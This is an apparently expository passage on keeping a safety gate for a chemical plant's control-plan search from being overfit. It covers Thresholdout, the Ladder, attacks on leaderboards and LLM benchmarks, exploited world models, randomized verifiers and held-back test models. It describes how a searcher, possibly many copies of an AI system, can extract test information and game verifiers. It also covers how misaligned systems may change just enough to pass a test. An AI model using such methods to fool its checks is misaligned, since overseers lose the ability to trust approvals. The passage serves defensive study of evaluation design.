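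Developers of medical algorithms face this problem when they update a product and want to test it again on the same patients' data. Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk (2018) adapted Thresholdout for this purpose in *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms*, but the paper on Guess and Check describes the datasets their bounds require as "unrealistically large". Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) instead used rounded test results and corrections for the number of modifications tested in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*.

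Proven bounds have failed to beat simple data splitting, which the paper on Guess and Check calls a major obstacle to adoption. Many users may also see little need for such protection, since Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting in Kaggle competitions without it.

### When the budget runs out

After B corrections, Thresholdout stops answering, and the gate must stop approving plans too. If several searchers share one gate, any of them can shut it down for the others by submitting 20 absurd estimates.

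De Stefani and Upfal object that the owners have to fix both k and B before they know how the search will go. Guess and Check avoids this by letting the margin of error widen as failures accumulate. It can keep answering forever, but the margins may eventually become too wide to be useful.

Woodworth and colleagues designed a gate that stays accurate indefinitely by charging its users for fresh data. It scores each plan on one set of scenarios, adds noise, and checks the score against a second set. If the scores on the two sets clearly differ, or the gate reaches a maximum number of answers, it retires both sets and buys new ones three times as large. Users pay a small fee for each query, and the fee falls over time. A user whose query reveals a clear difference also pays whatever the gate still needs to buy the next sets.

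With the plant's tolerance and β, the gate would start with two sets of about 228,000 scenarios. A searcher with a fixed list of 10,000 plans would very probably pay for no more than about 2.4 million scenarios in total. An adaptive searcher could pay for up to 1.4 million scenarios the first time it overfits, and the maximum charge triples with each new pair of sets. A variant built on Thresholdout sets a fee for each correction in advance, which avoids sudden large charges but makes ordinary queries more expensive. In both designs, a searcher can pay for more answers, and all of them will be accurate except with the small probability that the guarantee allows.

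The owners can give the retired scenarios to the searcher, which can use them to improve its low-compute model and so need fewer corrections. This doesn't weaken the guarantee as long as the new scenarios are independent of the old ones.

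## Reporting only clear improvements

A searcher that only wants the best plan doesn't need a score for every plan it tries, as long as it learns when it has found a better one. The Ladder, the leaderboard rule that Blum and Hardt designed for machine-learning competitions, gives out only this information. In the plant it would work as follows:

1. The owners choose a margin η.
2. The searcher submits a plan q, and the gate computes its failure rate q(S).
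3. If q(S) is lower than the last reported score by more than η, the gate rounds q(S) to the nearest multiple of η and reports it as the new best. It always reports a score for the first plan.
4. Otherwise the gate repeats the last reported score.

The gate adds no noise. The reported score only has to stay close to the lowest true failure rate among the plans submitted so far, and the searcher gets no estimate for the others. Because this guarantee is weaker, the limit of about n² queries does not apply to the Ladder.

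### Counting the plans a searcher could reach

The proof is another union bound over possible transcripts:

1. Draw a tree with the searcher's first plan at the root. Each possible answer leads along a branch to the plan that the searcher would submit next. The tree doesn't depend on which scenarios the engineers draw.
2. Each improvement lowers the reported score by at least η, and scores lie between 0 and 1. Any path through the tree therefore contains at most about 1/η improvements, however long it is.
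3. To locate a plan in the tree, it is enough to list the round in which it appears, the earlier rounds in which the score improved, and the new score each time. The tree therefore holds at most (4k/η)^(1/η + 2) plans.
4. Hoeffding's inequality covers each of these plans, and the union bound covers them all.

The result is

Pr[ the reported score is off by more than τ′ + η ] ≤ exp( −2τ′²n + (1/η + 2)·ln(4k/η) + 1 )

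where τ′ is the allowance for sampling error. If τ′ and η are both 0.02, the middle term for 10,000 plans is 52 × ln(2,000,000), or about 754. Setting the right side equal to β = 0.05 gives n = (754.4 + 1 + 3.0)/0.0008, or about 948,000 scenarios for a total error of four points. A million plans would need only about 1.25 million.

When τ′ and η are equal, the two large terms in the exponent balance when η³ is roughly (log k)/n, so the error shrinks in proportion to ((log k)/n)^(1/3). Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many scenarios. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can achieve an error below order √((log k)/n), even for a fixed list of submissions.

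An error of four points is too large for a plant with a limit of 3 percent, because even a reported score of zero wouldn't show that a plan was safe. But half of that error comes from the margin and the rounding, which affect only what the searcher sees. The union bound covers the exact score of every plan in the tree, so the owners can read all 10,000 exact scores, each within two points of the truth, as long as nothing they read reaches the searcher. When the search is over, they can approve a plan whose exact score is 1 percent or less.

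The searcher gets little guidance near the end of the search, though. Once the reported score is down to 2 percent, no plan can beat it by more than two points, so the searcher can't tell a plan that fails in 2 percent of scenarios from one that never fails.

### A majority vote of random guesses

Blum and Hardt also devised an attack on ordinary leaderboards. The contestants have to predict hidden yes-no labels, and the attacker knows nothing about them:

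1. Submit k lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that turn out to be right more than half the time.
3. For each example, take a majority vote of the kept lists, and submit the result.

As in the recipe with 9,999 settings, small chance gains add up, and the final score overstates the true accuracy by on the order of √(k/n). Rounding doesn't prevent this unless it is coarser than about 1/√n. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, so the attack remained effective for public sets of up to ten billion examples. In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, Zheng (2015) ran a version of the attack on 1,000 examples and reached a score of 80 percent within 1,000 submissions, though the true accuracy was 50 percent.

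In their own simulation, Blum and Hardt used 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of them for the public score. The ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate. They strengthened the attack on the Ladder by keeping only the lists that set a new record, since the attacker had learned nothing from the others. The Ladder's error still fell within the range that luck alone would produce among k random lists. Every record makes the next one harder to set, so the attacker ends up with only about log k useful lists.

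They then replayed 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. Within the top ten, the Ladder swapped two places in the private ranking and rearranged three in the public one. These changes were not statistically significant. The competition had seen little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest contestants.

In these experiments Blum and Hardt used a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically. A submission has to beat the best one so far by more than the standard error of the difference between them. Zheng found a way around this rule. The attacker submits a list with equal numbers of zeros and ones, then swaps a zero with a one. If both labels were wrong before, the error falls by 2/n. The standard error is only about 1.4/n, because the two lists differ in two places, so the leaderboard reports an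 improvement. The attacker can repeat this to correct the labels two at a time. A fixed margin of two points blocks this attack, so it is the safer choice for a gate.

No margin protects against systematic errors such as the missing valve failure. The Ladder may even make them easier for a searcher to find, because it hides the small gains that come from chance but still reports the large apparent gains that large errors in the simulator can produce.

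### Keeping the attack going, and adding noise

The majority-vote attack fails against the Ladder because its submissions stop setting new records. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) shows how an attacker can keep setting them. Suppose the attacker already knows some of the labels for certain. It deliberately gets them wrong at first and corrects a few more in each submission, while guessing the other labels at random. Each submission then beats the last by more than the margin, however accurate the random guesses are, and the leaderboard has to report a score. The attacker subtracts the known labels' contribution from that score and learns how accurate the guesses were.

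This *shifted* attack can continue for only about 1/η submissions. It can still cause an error of order n^(−1/3), and Hardt proves that no leaderboard can improve on this rate if the scores it reports are always close to the exact ones. If the plant's owners have 948,000 scenarios, fifty useful answers give an error of about √(50/948,000), or 0.7 points, which is within the two points the design allows for sampling error.

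Hardt's *Shaky Ladder* does better by adding noise to the threshold, to each comparison and to each reported score, as in the sparse vector technique. The privacy loss then grows with the square root of the number of improvements, and the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), ignoring logarithmic factors. A faster rate would also give a better way to answer general adaptive queries, so Hardt expects further progress to need new methods.

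The better rate doesn't help at the plant's scale. With the constants in Hardt's proof, and ignoring one that the proof leaves unspecified, a total error of four points would require over 300 million scenarios. But when Hardt simulated the majority-vote attack with different amounts of Gaussian noise, a standard deviation of 3/√n was enough to remove most of the bias. With 948,000 scenarios that is only 0.3 points, so the owners could add this noise as a precaution without losing much accuracy.

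### One searcher with many accounts

A leaderboard usually keeps a separate best score for each account, which gives contestants a reason to open more than one. ImageNet (2015) announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times to its test server in under six months, about four times as many submissions as the limit of two a week allowed. The organisers warned that such a team could pick whichever of many similar models scored best by chance, and could also use the test data to decide which methods to develop. They asked the team not to submit again for 12 months. The team apologised and called it a mistake.

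Zheng extended the Ladder's guarantee to a searcher with M accounts. In Zheng's simplified version, the leaderboard shows each account's best score so far, rounded to steps of η, and the error is of order (M·log k/n)^(1/3). The number of submissions still enters only through its logarithm, but the number of scenarios needed grows almost in proportion to the number of accounts. For 10,000 plans and a total error of four points, Zheng's formula gives:

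| Accounts | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 327,000 |
| 10 | 3.1 million |
| 30 | 9.3 million |

The figure for one account is lower than the 948,000 from Blum and Hardt's theorem because Zheng uses steps of four points instead of two and a tighter count of the possible answers. For a total error of two points, one account would need about 2.5 million scenarios, roughly a tenth of what Gaussian noise requires. But the noisy gate gives the searcher a usable score for every plan.

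If the searcher opens a new account for every plan, the Ladder becomes an ordinary leaderboard and the majority-vote attack works again. Hiding the scores and showing only exact ranks doesn't help either. Zheng describes an attacker who uses one account to submit a random list of labels and a second account to submit the same list with one label changed. The ranks show which list is better. The attacker then changes another label in the better list and submits it from the lower-ranked account, which overtakes the other account only if the change was right. Repeating this leads to a perfect score.

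A safety gate doesn't need to rank contestants, so it can avoid the problem by keeping one record for everybody and showing every searcher the same best score. All the searchers then count as one account, and the error bound grows only with the logarithm of their combined submissions. This matters most when the searcher is an AI system, since it may run as hundreds of copies that share what they learn.

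### Several ways to be best

The Ladder works because few submissions can set a record. This is no longer true when people judge plans by several criteria and disagree about their importance. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, by Youssef Allouah and John Duchi, examines a leaderboard with d criteria. In each round, the searcher submits a model and a user chooses a weight for each criterion. The leaderboard reports only the best weighted score among the models submitted so far.

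Their example of how records multiply has two criteria, which in the plant could be the failure rates for fires and for toxic leaks. (The rates are far too high for a real plant, but they keep the arithmetic simple.)

| Plan | Fires | Leaks | Equal weights | Leaks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If the searcher submits the plans in this order, B beats A by 0.1 under equal weights. C is no improvement under equal weights, but it beats both earlier plans by at least 0.3 when only leaks count. A leaderboard with fixed equal weights would therefore report nothing new for C, while one that lets the searcher choose the weights would have to reveal C's score when the searcher counts only leaks.

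The *frontier capacity* for a margin γ is the length of the longest possible sequence in which each set of scores beats all the earlier ones by at least γ under some permitted weighting of the criteria. With a single criterion, the capacity is about 1/γ, as in the Ladder. If users may look at any one of d criteria but not combine them, it is 1 + d⌊1/γ⌋, or 251 for five criteria and a margin of 0.02. If users may choose any weights, it grows exponentially with d, and the proven upper limit for the same five criteria and margin is 51⁵, or about 345 million.

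A large capacity lets a searcher use the shifted attack almost without limit. The searcher prepares a long sequence of score profiles, each the best by a clear margin under its own weighting, and attaches a small extra query to each. Because the margin is larger than any effect the query can have, each submission is certain to become the best under its weighting, and its reported score reveals the answer to the query. The leaderboard then answers general adaptive queries, although it was meant to track only the best.

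For a fixed accuracy, Allouah and Duchi prove that the size of the test set needed in the worst case depends on the number of criteria as follows:

- With any fixed number of criteria, it grows in proportion to log k.
- As the number of criteria rises, it grows exponentially.
- Once there are about log k criteria, up to a constant factor, it reaches the order of √k. This is the same rate as for general adaptive queries, so adding more criteria does no further harm.

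The natural logarithm of 10,000 is only about nine, but the theorem's constant is unspecified, so nobody can tell from the theorem whether nine hazards would be too many. Fixing the list of weightings in advance doesn't prevent the growth if the list is long and varied. Hiding the scores and naming only the approximate winner doesn't prevent it either, because the searcher can submit its query alongside a plan with a known score, see which wins, and find the answer by binary search.

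### The Frontier Ladder

Allouah and Duchi also designed a leaderboard, the *Frontier Ladder*, that comes close to these limits. It keeps a short list of noisy score profiles and uses that list to answer every request. When a new model arrives, the algorithm finds the permitted weighting under which the model improves most on the list. It then uses a noisy threshold test to check whether this improvement is large enough. If it is, the algorithm adds noise to each of the model's scores and puts the result on the list.

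The test has to consider every permitted weighting, not only the one the current user chose. Suppose the list contains a plan with scores (0, 1), the current user cares only about the first hazard, and a new plan arrives with scores (1, 0). The new plan looks useless to this user, but it would be perfect for a later user who cares only about the second hazard.

Frontier capacity limits how many profiles can ever join the list, so it also limits the privacy loss. The number of scenarios needed grows roughly with the square root of the capacity. When the capacity is very large, a gate works better if it ignores the list and reports the best score with noise. The theorems don't specify their constants, so the plant's owners can't calculate how many scenarios they would need.

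### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

To test whether the weakness matters on real data, Allouah and Duchi attacked saved results from four benchmarks that score language models on several tasks. For each benchmark, they picked two strong models with different weaknesses and submitted thousands of random *routers*, which are rules that send each question to one of the two models. Both models' answers were already saved, so scoring a router didn't require running the models again. The last submission was a majority vote of the routers that had looked good based on the feedback.

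They compared two kinds of feedback. *Scalar* feedback reported a router's overall score only if it set a new record. *Pareto* feedback reported a router's score on each task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. They ran 250 trials per benchmark, each with a new random split of the questions into a reused set and a held-out set. A false winner is a final router that ranked first against the real models on the reused set but not on the held-out set. The score gap is the largest difference in a trial between the published best score and the best score on held-out questions. The table shows the 90th percentile of this gap.

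| Benchmark | Criteria | Score gap in points (Pareto / scalar) | False winners (Pareto / scalar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 6.4 / 3.9 | 93.2% / 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 10.5 / 7.2 | 88.4% / 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 99.2% / 0.8% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 11.9 / 3.5 | 100% / 61.2% |
| Average | | 8.4 / 4.1 | 95.2% / 48.5% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial. On HELM Capabilities, the average rank under Pareto feedback was 1.3 on the reused questions and 5.7 on the held-out ones.

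The number of routers that received feedback explains much of the difference. On HELM Capabilities, about 1,018 of some 32,000 random routers got a Pareto report, while about two set a scalar record. The false winners under scalar feedback probably come mostly from the winner's curse, since the final router combined only a couple of the luckiest candidates. Unlike the Ladder, neither kind of feedback required a margin. Adding a half-point margin on HELM Capabilities lowered the rate of false winners to 66.8 percent with Pareto feedback and 8.4 percent with scalar feedback. Larger margins lowered the rate further but also began to hide real improvements.

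### Scores for separate hazards

A safety check for the plant could easily give this kind of feedback. Engineers want separate failure rates for hazards such as fires, leaks and explosions, and a searcher can make faster progress if it sees them too. The safest arrangement is to show the searcher one score fixed in advance, such as the share of runs in which any hazard occurs, and to show the breakdown only to the owners. The plant then needs no more scenarios than it would for a single hazard. Refusing other weightings loses little, because a plan has to be acceptable on every hazard at once.

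If the searcher must have a breakdown by hazard, the gate can run a separate Ladder for each one. By Zheng's way of counting, five hazards would take about 1.6 million scenarios for a total error of four points, compared with 327,000 for one. But the five best scores may come from five different plans, so they don't show whether any single plan is good.

Giving even a short reason for each rejection can greatly increase the number of scenarios needed. With at most 20 passes and exact verdicts, the owners needed about 181,000 scenarios to check the final plan. If every rejection also named one of five hazards as the cause, the number of possible transcripts would grow by a factor of up to 5¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the same guarantee would require about 20 million scenarios.

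These figures are set to protect against the worst possible searcher. Allouah and Duchi say that their attacks establish a vulnerability, but not how often ordinary development runs into it. They built their routers to exploit the feedback, and few engineers would submit 32,000 random combinations of two plans. But the reassuring surveys of Kaggle and ImageNet covered leaderboards with a single main score, so they are weak evidence about a gate that reports five scores. Owners who want to release the breakdown can repeat the trial search on two sets of scenarios with the separate scores switched on, and compare the results for each hazard as well as for the total.

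## Randomizing the verifying model or the tasks it checks

Leaderboards and noisy gates keep one verifying model and limit what the searcher learns about it. The engineers could instead make the model unpredictable, so that the searcher has no fixed target to study. They could add randomness to its simulations, let a hidden group of models vote, or draw the tests at random from a secret list.

### Chance inside the simulator

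Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent to play a video game inside a learned simulation of it. The player must dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game. The researchers recorded 10,000 games played with random actions and trained neural networks on them to predict the next frame and whether the player dies. They then searched for a controller, with 1,088 adjustable numbers, that survived as long as possible in the simulation.

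Some controllers survived by exploiting the simulator's faults. They moved in ways that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The controllers could read the simulator's internal state, which made such faults easier to find.

The simulator predicts a range of possible next frames, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how widely it samples from that range. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in 100 real games:

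| Temperature | Average simulated score | Average real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores about 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores were slightly worse than random. The best controller was trained at a temperature of 1.15 and scored higher in the real game than in the simulated one. At a temperature of 1.30, the simulated game was so hard that the controller learned less.

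Unpredictability explains only part of this improvement. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulator almost always produces the most likely next frame, so the monsters never fire, whatever the player does. Raising the temperature brought the fireballs back. Temperatures above 1 made the game harsher than the simulator's best prediction, much like the deliberate pessimism that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. The researchers found the best temperature by playing the real game, but the owners of a chemical plant can't freely experiment on the real plant.

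Noise that leaves the average unchanged gives much less protection. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) examined a standard training method that uses simulated runs to estimate how to improve a policy. They prove that zero-mean reward noise leaves this estimate correct on average, and that the extra variance shrinks as the number of runs grows. A searcher with enough runs can therefore average the noise away. Temperature helps because it changes the simulator's average predictions.

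For the plant's relief valve, a higher temperature would help only if the learned simulator already gives sticking a probability above zero. Suppose that probability is one in 10,000, when the true figure is one in ten. Temperature divides the logarithm of the odds, so the engineers would have to raise it to about 4.2 to correct the error. Other events that should happen 1 percent of the time would then happen about 25 percent of the time.

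### Learned simulators since 2018

Later theory suggests that some exploitation is almost unavoidable. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026) call a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. They prove that if the searcher can adjust its policy continuously, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same.

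These reversals may be small, but their maximum size grows with how far ahead the model has to predict. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most 0.001. A tight bound then limits the reversal to about 0.09 out of a possible 10 when about ten steps count toward the total reward, and to about 9 out of 100 when about 100 steps count.

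Robotics researchers who train policies in learned video simulators see the same problem. *WoVR* (2026) describes simulated runs that look plausible but are physically wrong, and warns that training on them rewards a robot for exploiting the errors. In *PlayWorld* (2026), some policies partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality but earned high simulated rewards, and very long training could make a policy worse. *PlayWorld* nevertheless reports that the simulator's errors did less harm than one might expect.

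A common remedy is to trust the simulator less where its predictions are uncertain. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes several methods from 2020 and 2021 that discourage policies from entering those regions, for example by penalising them. *HaWMPO* (2026) gives less weight to simulated runs that seem unreliable. Its policies succeeded in 63.7 percent of attempts on three sets of robot tasks, compared with 48.7 percent for the original policy and 60.9 percent for the best rival method.

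*Dream-MPC* (2026) found little sign of exploitation on one task, swinging up a jointed pendulum, probably because the method predicts only a short way ahead and replans at every step. A gate that approves a whole control plan in advance has neither advantage.

### Hiding the algorithm's random numbers

Using several models also makes faults harder to exploit. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, trained simulated robots to walk and swim using learned models of their movements. With one model, the policy's predicted performance could keep rising while its real performance fell. With 5, 10 or 20 models, real performance improved steadily. All the models learned from the same data and differed only in their random starting weights and the order of that data.

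The researchers got the most reliable results by picking a model at random for each simulated step. Taking the median or mean of five models' predictions did not prevent overfitting.

A gate shouldn't copy the random choice, because a searcher needs only one approval. If the gate picked one model for each query, a plan that fooled a tenth of the models would pass after about ten tries. Picking a new model at every step avoids this, but it amounts to using a single blended simulator, which a searcher can exploit like any other.

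Computer scientists have found a safer way to combine several randomly built copies, having had a similar problem with algorithms that use random numbers to save memory. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) gives a classic example, an algorithm that estimates the sum of the squares of a list of numbers. It gives each position a secret plus or minus sign, adds up the signed numbers and squares the total. For any list fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average. But someone who has learned the signs can make a list of 100 entries, each +1 or −1, in which every entry matches its sign. The estimate will then be 10,000, when the true answer is 100.

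Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy*, protect such algorithms by treating the secret random numbers as the private data:

1. They run many copies of the algorithm, each with its own random numbers.
2. They keep reporting the previous answer until a noisy count suggests that about half the copies disagree with it. This is the sparse vector technique.
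3. They then compute a new answer as a *private median*, a value near the middle of the copies' answers that they choose with enough randomness to hide the influence of any one copy.

Suppose each copy is right with probability 9/10 on any input fixed in advance. Because the reported answers are private, they reveal little about any copy's random numbers. This privacy limits overfitting, so at least 8/10 of the copies are right even on an input that someone chose after seeing earlier answers. At least 4/10 of the copies' answers lie on each side of the private median, and at most 2/10 are wrong, so the median lies between two right answers.

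The simplest defence is to use each copy once, which takes T copies for T queries. The private version needs only about √T copies, ignoring logarithmic factors, because of the sharper composition theorem. It needs fewer if the answer seldom changes.

These results cover algorithms that return a number. *On Differential Privacy for Adaptively Solving Search Problems via Sketching* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to algorithms that return an object, such as a close match in a database. An object can reveal much more about the hidden random numbers. If each query has at most s acceptable answers, the paper's method for finding close matches needs about s·√T copies.

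A similar problem could arise if the plant's gate gave a reason for each rejection. Suppose the list of scenarios is public and only the models are secret. For each plan it rejects, the gate reports one scenario in which the plan fails. If a plan fails in 5 percent of 16,100 scenarios, there are 805 acceptable answers. For 10,000 queries, s·√T is then 80,500, so it would be better to use a new copy for each query, which takes only 10,000 copies. If the gate instead reported one of five hazards, s·√T would be at most 500. These figures ignore logarithmic factors.

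### How many networks a vote needs

In the plant, the copies could be separately trained neural networks that vote on whether a plan is safe. Suppose that for any plan written in advance, at least 90 percent of the networks that the training procedure could produce would judge it correctly. (This can't be true of plans very close to the limit.) The vote is then correct as long as its result is within 40 percentage points of what all possible networks would give.

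The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the tolerance, so raising the tolerance from two points to 40 makes the sample 400 times smaller. Gaussian noise then requires 60,000 networks instead of 24 million scenarios. Exact votes require fewer networks at this scale. The table shows how many networks would make all 10,000 verdicts correct with at least 95 percent probability. The figures for exact votes are based on the number of possible transcripts.

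| Rule | Networks needed |
|---|---|
| New networks for every plan | 190,000 |
| Noisy vote | 60,000 |
| Exact vote, any number of passes | 13,600 |
| Exact vote, at most 20 passes | 300 |
| Exact vote, stopping at the first pass | 19 |

The last figure is so low because a majority of 19 networks misjudges a fixed plan only about four times in a million. Noise becomes worthwhile only above roughly 200,000 unrestricted queries.

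These figures assume that the networks are *independent*, which here means only that the engineers draw each network's seed separately and the searcher learns nothing about the networks except their verdicts. Networks trained on the same records can meet both conditions. But if the records are misleading, most of the networks may be wrong about the same plan, and the assumption of 90 percent accuracy fails.

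The engineers can give each network its own share of the records, so that picking a network at random also picks the records it was trained on. Splitting 16,100 records among 300 networks leaves about 54 for each, probably too few to learn how a chemical plant behaves. With 19 networks, each gets about 850. Even then, the networks may share a design, or an earlier stage of training, as some of the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues combined did.

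Separate shares also allow *private voting*, in which the gate counts the votes, adds noise to the count, and reports only which side won. Replacing one record changes at most one network and so at most one vote, which means the same noise hides both the records and the seeds. With 60,000 networks, the noise has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, too little to overturn a majority of 90 to 10. Each verdict still uses some of the privacy budget, so the gate must eventually stop or bring in new networks.

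### Training the world model privately

The engineers can avoid a limit on queries by adding the noise during training instead. At each training step they cap how much any one record can change the network's weights, then add noise to the combined change. The finished weights are differentially private with respect to the records, and anything computed from them is too, by post-processing. The gate can then answer any number of queries without adding noise, and the owners could even publish the network.

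Hassidim and colleagues take a theorem from work on adaptive data analysis that covers any yes-no test for records that someone devises after studying the private network, such as whether the network predicts a record badly. The share of training records that meet the test will be within 10ε of the share in the whole distribution, except with probability δ/ε. With ε = 0.002 and δ = 0.0001, the two shares differ by less than two percentage points with 95 percent probability, provided there are at least 922,000 records. At ε = 0.1 the limit is 100 points, so the theorem guarantees nothing, and developers who train neural networks privately often accept an ε of 1 or more.

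Even a strong guarantee doesn't make the network accurate. The noise added during training can cause further mistakes that remain in the finished network, and a searcher with unlimited queries can look for them.

The guarantee also covers only conditions like those in the records. Kurutach and colleagues point out that optimising a policy steers it towards situations where data are scarce and the model is inaccurate. For example, a new control plan might take the plant to temperatures and pressures that no earlier plan reached.

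### Drawing the tasks at random

The owners can also hide which tests they will run. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the NeurIPS conference, analyses this approach for benchmarks of AI models. It assumes that society cares about a large set of tasks and the evaluator knows only some of them. A developer who wants a high score has no reason to work on anything outside a fixed list that the evaluator has announced. But if the evaluator draws a task at random from a hidden list, the developer doesn't know what is on it and has to prepare for every task that might be, including some the evaluator has never thought of.

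Secrecy can sometimes reduce the harm from systematic error. If the searcher knows that relief valves stick and suspects that the owners test for it, it has a reason to avoid plans that rely on the valve, even though the simulator omits the fault. This works only if the searcher anticipates tests, so it has no effect on a simple optimiser that reacts to scores. A searcher that needs only one approval might also take the risk.

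The benefit fades as the developer sees more tests and learns what kinds of task the evaluator uses. Truong and colleagues assume that the developer starts with correct beliefs about which tasks matter and then updates them by Bayes' rule. After the developer has seen m tasks, its specialisation costs society at most

4Bm / (m + |F|)

where |F| is the number of tasks that matter. B is the largest difference between any two models' scores on the same task, not the budget of corrections in Thresholdout. If scores run from 0 to 1, B is at most 1.

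Suppose that 10,000 tasks matter and the evaluator uses ten a week. After a year the developer has seen 520, and the bound on the loss is about 0.20. At one task a week, the bound after a year is about 0.02. With B = 1, the bound is at least the largest possible loss once m reaches a third of |F|, so it no longer guarantees anything. If only 400 tasks matter, this happens after 14 weeks at ten tasks a week.

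Even this bound depends on the developer updating its beliefs slowly. The proof gives the developer's initial beliefs as much weight as |F| observed tasks, but the theorem as stated gives them the weight of only one. With that weight, the same argument would give a bound of 4Bm/(m + 1), which guarantees nothing after a single task.

Using fewer tasks per round means the developer learns about the task list more slowly, but it makes the scores less reliable. Suppose the evaluator has 90 tasks, and one model's scores on them have a standard deviation of 30 points. If each round uses one task chosen at random, the model's result also has a standard deviation of 30 points. With ten tasks per round, this falls to about nine points, but the developer learns about the list ten times as fast.

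Replacing old tasks with new ones of the same kind doesn't stop the leak. If none of hundreds of tests involves a relief valve, the developer will conclude that it can ignore relief valves, even if no test is ever repeated. The evaluator has to add the kinds of task it has been missing, which it can identify from accident reports, audits and users' complaints.

Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test for language models. The questions covered eight skills, but the evaluator began by testing only four. Without any correction, the loss from specialisation kept growing. When the evaluator shifted a tenth or a fifth of its testing towards a newly discovered gap in each round, the loss rose at first and then fell. With a tenth shifted and the same 30-point spread, their formula for balancing leakage against noise puts the best number of tasks at about two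 per round. The developers were also simulated. Real evaluators may struggle to keep up, since HELM, a large public benchmark, grew by only about 20 sets of tests in five years.

### Faults that every draw shares

Drawing a new model or test at random can't remove a fault that every possible draw contains. If 300 networks all learn from a simulator in which the valve always closes, they will all pass the hot-running plan. A hidden list of tests will also miss the fault if the owners run every test in that simulator.

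The engineers could also randomize the valve's probability of sticking. If each simulated run drew it at random from between 0 and 20 percent, the hot-running plan would fail in about 7 percent of runs, and the gate would reject it. Roboticists call this *domain randomization* and use it to prepare controllers for differences between a simulator and the real world. Like a pessimistic model, it helps only if the engineers suspect that the valve might stick.

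## Keeping a second model for one final check

When every random draw from a simulator contains the same fault, the owners need a second model that was built differently. They can hide it during the search and consult it once, just before they approve a plan. Because the searcher never queries this *held-back model*, it can't adapt its plans to the model's answers.

Sampling error is easy to control with a held-back model. The engineers draw new scenarios for it, and the searcher chooses a final plan without learning anything about them. Hoeffding's inequality for a single plan therefore applies, and about 4,600 scenarios are enough to score the plan to within two points with 95 percent confidence. That number doesn't depend on how many queries the search made, even if the first model returned exact scores throughout. By comparison, giving noisy scores for 10,000 plans took 24 million scenarios.

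A pass-or-fail verdict needs even fewer scenarios. If a plan must score 1 percent or less on the held-back model to pass, 300 scenarios are enough to give a plan that exceeds the 3 percent limit less than a 5 percent chance of passing.

The final check can reject a bad plan, but the searcher still has to use the first model to find a good one. If the searcher overfits that model, its plan will fail the check and the owners will have nothing to run. Noise and query limits on the first model are still useful because they make the searcher more likely to find a plan that will pass the check.

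### Selecting with a test or optimising against it

In 2025, alignment researchers debated whether developers should use a test for misaligned AI systems (systems with aims their developers didn't intend) during training or save it for the end. Suppose 10 percent of the developers' training ideas produce a good system, and the test passes 90 percent of good systems and fails 90 percent of bad ones. Suppose also that a slight change is enough to make a failing bad system pass.

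If the developers train their systems to pass the test, the bad ones will probably change just enough to pass. A passing system then has about a 10 percent chance of being good, the same as with no test. The developers could instead leave the test out of training, discard any system that fails, and start again with another idea. Out of 100 systems, nine good ones and nine bad ones would pass, so a passing system would have a 50 percent chance of being good. The developers would need five or six attempts on average to get a system that passes.

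The result depends heavily on what share of the candidates are good and how well the test separates good from bad. If 1 percent of systems are good and the test is twice as likely to pass a good system as a bad one, a system that passes has a 2 percent chance of being good. Passing seven such tests would raise that chance to 56 percent, but only if the tests' errors were independent.

Critics replied that the boundary between training and testing is blurred. Ordinary training already rewards behaviour related to the test, and developers use earlier results to choose what to try next. Bayes' rule also shows that training on a test can be worthwhile:

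odds that a passing system is good = odds before the test × Pr[pass | good] / Pr[pass | bad]

Training on the test makes the last ratio smaller, but it may also increase the share of systems that are good. If that share rose from 10 to 60 percent, the developers would be better off than with the held-back test, even if every system then passed.

The critics also doubted that separate attempts are independent, since the ideas come from the same community. If the share of good systems is either 19 percent or 1 percent, with equal probability, the average is still 10 percent, and a system that passes on the first attempt still has a 50 percent chance of being good. But every failure makes the lower figure more likely. If ten systems fail and the eleventh passes, it has only about a 25 percent chance of being good.

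For the plant, the case for holding the second model back is stronger than the case for using it in training. A searcher that can query the second model may learn that valves stick, or it may learn what that model leaves out. Either would raise its scores, so the owners couldn't tell from the scores which it had learned. They can get most of the benefit the critics describe by adding every failure they know about to the first model. The second model then has to catch failures they don't know about.

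### When both models make the same mistake

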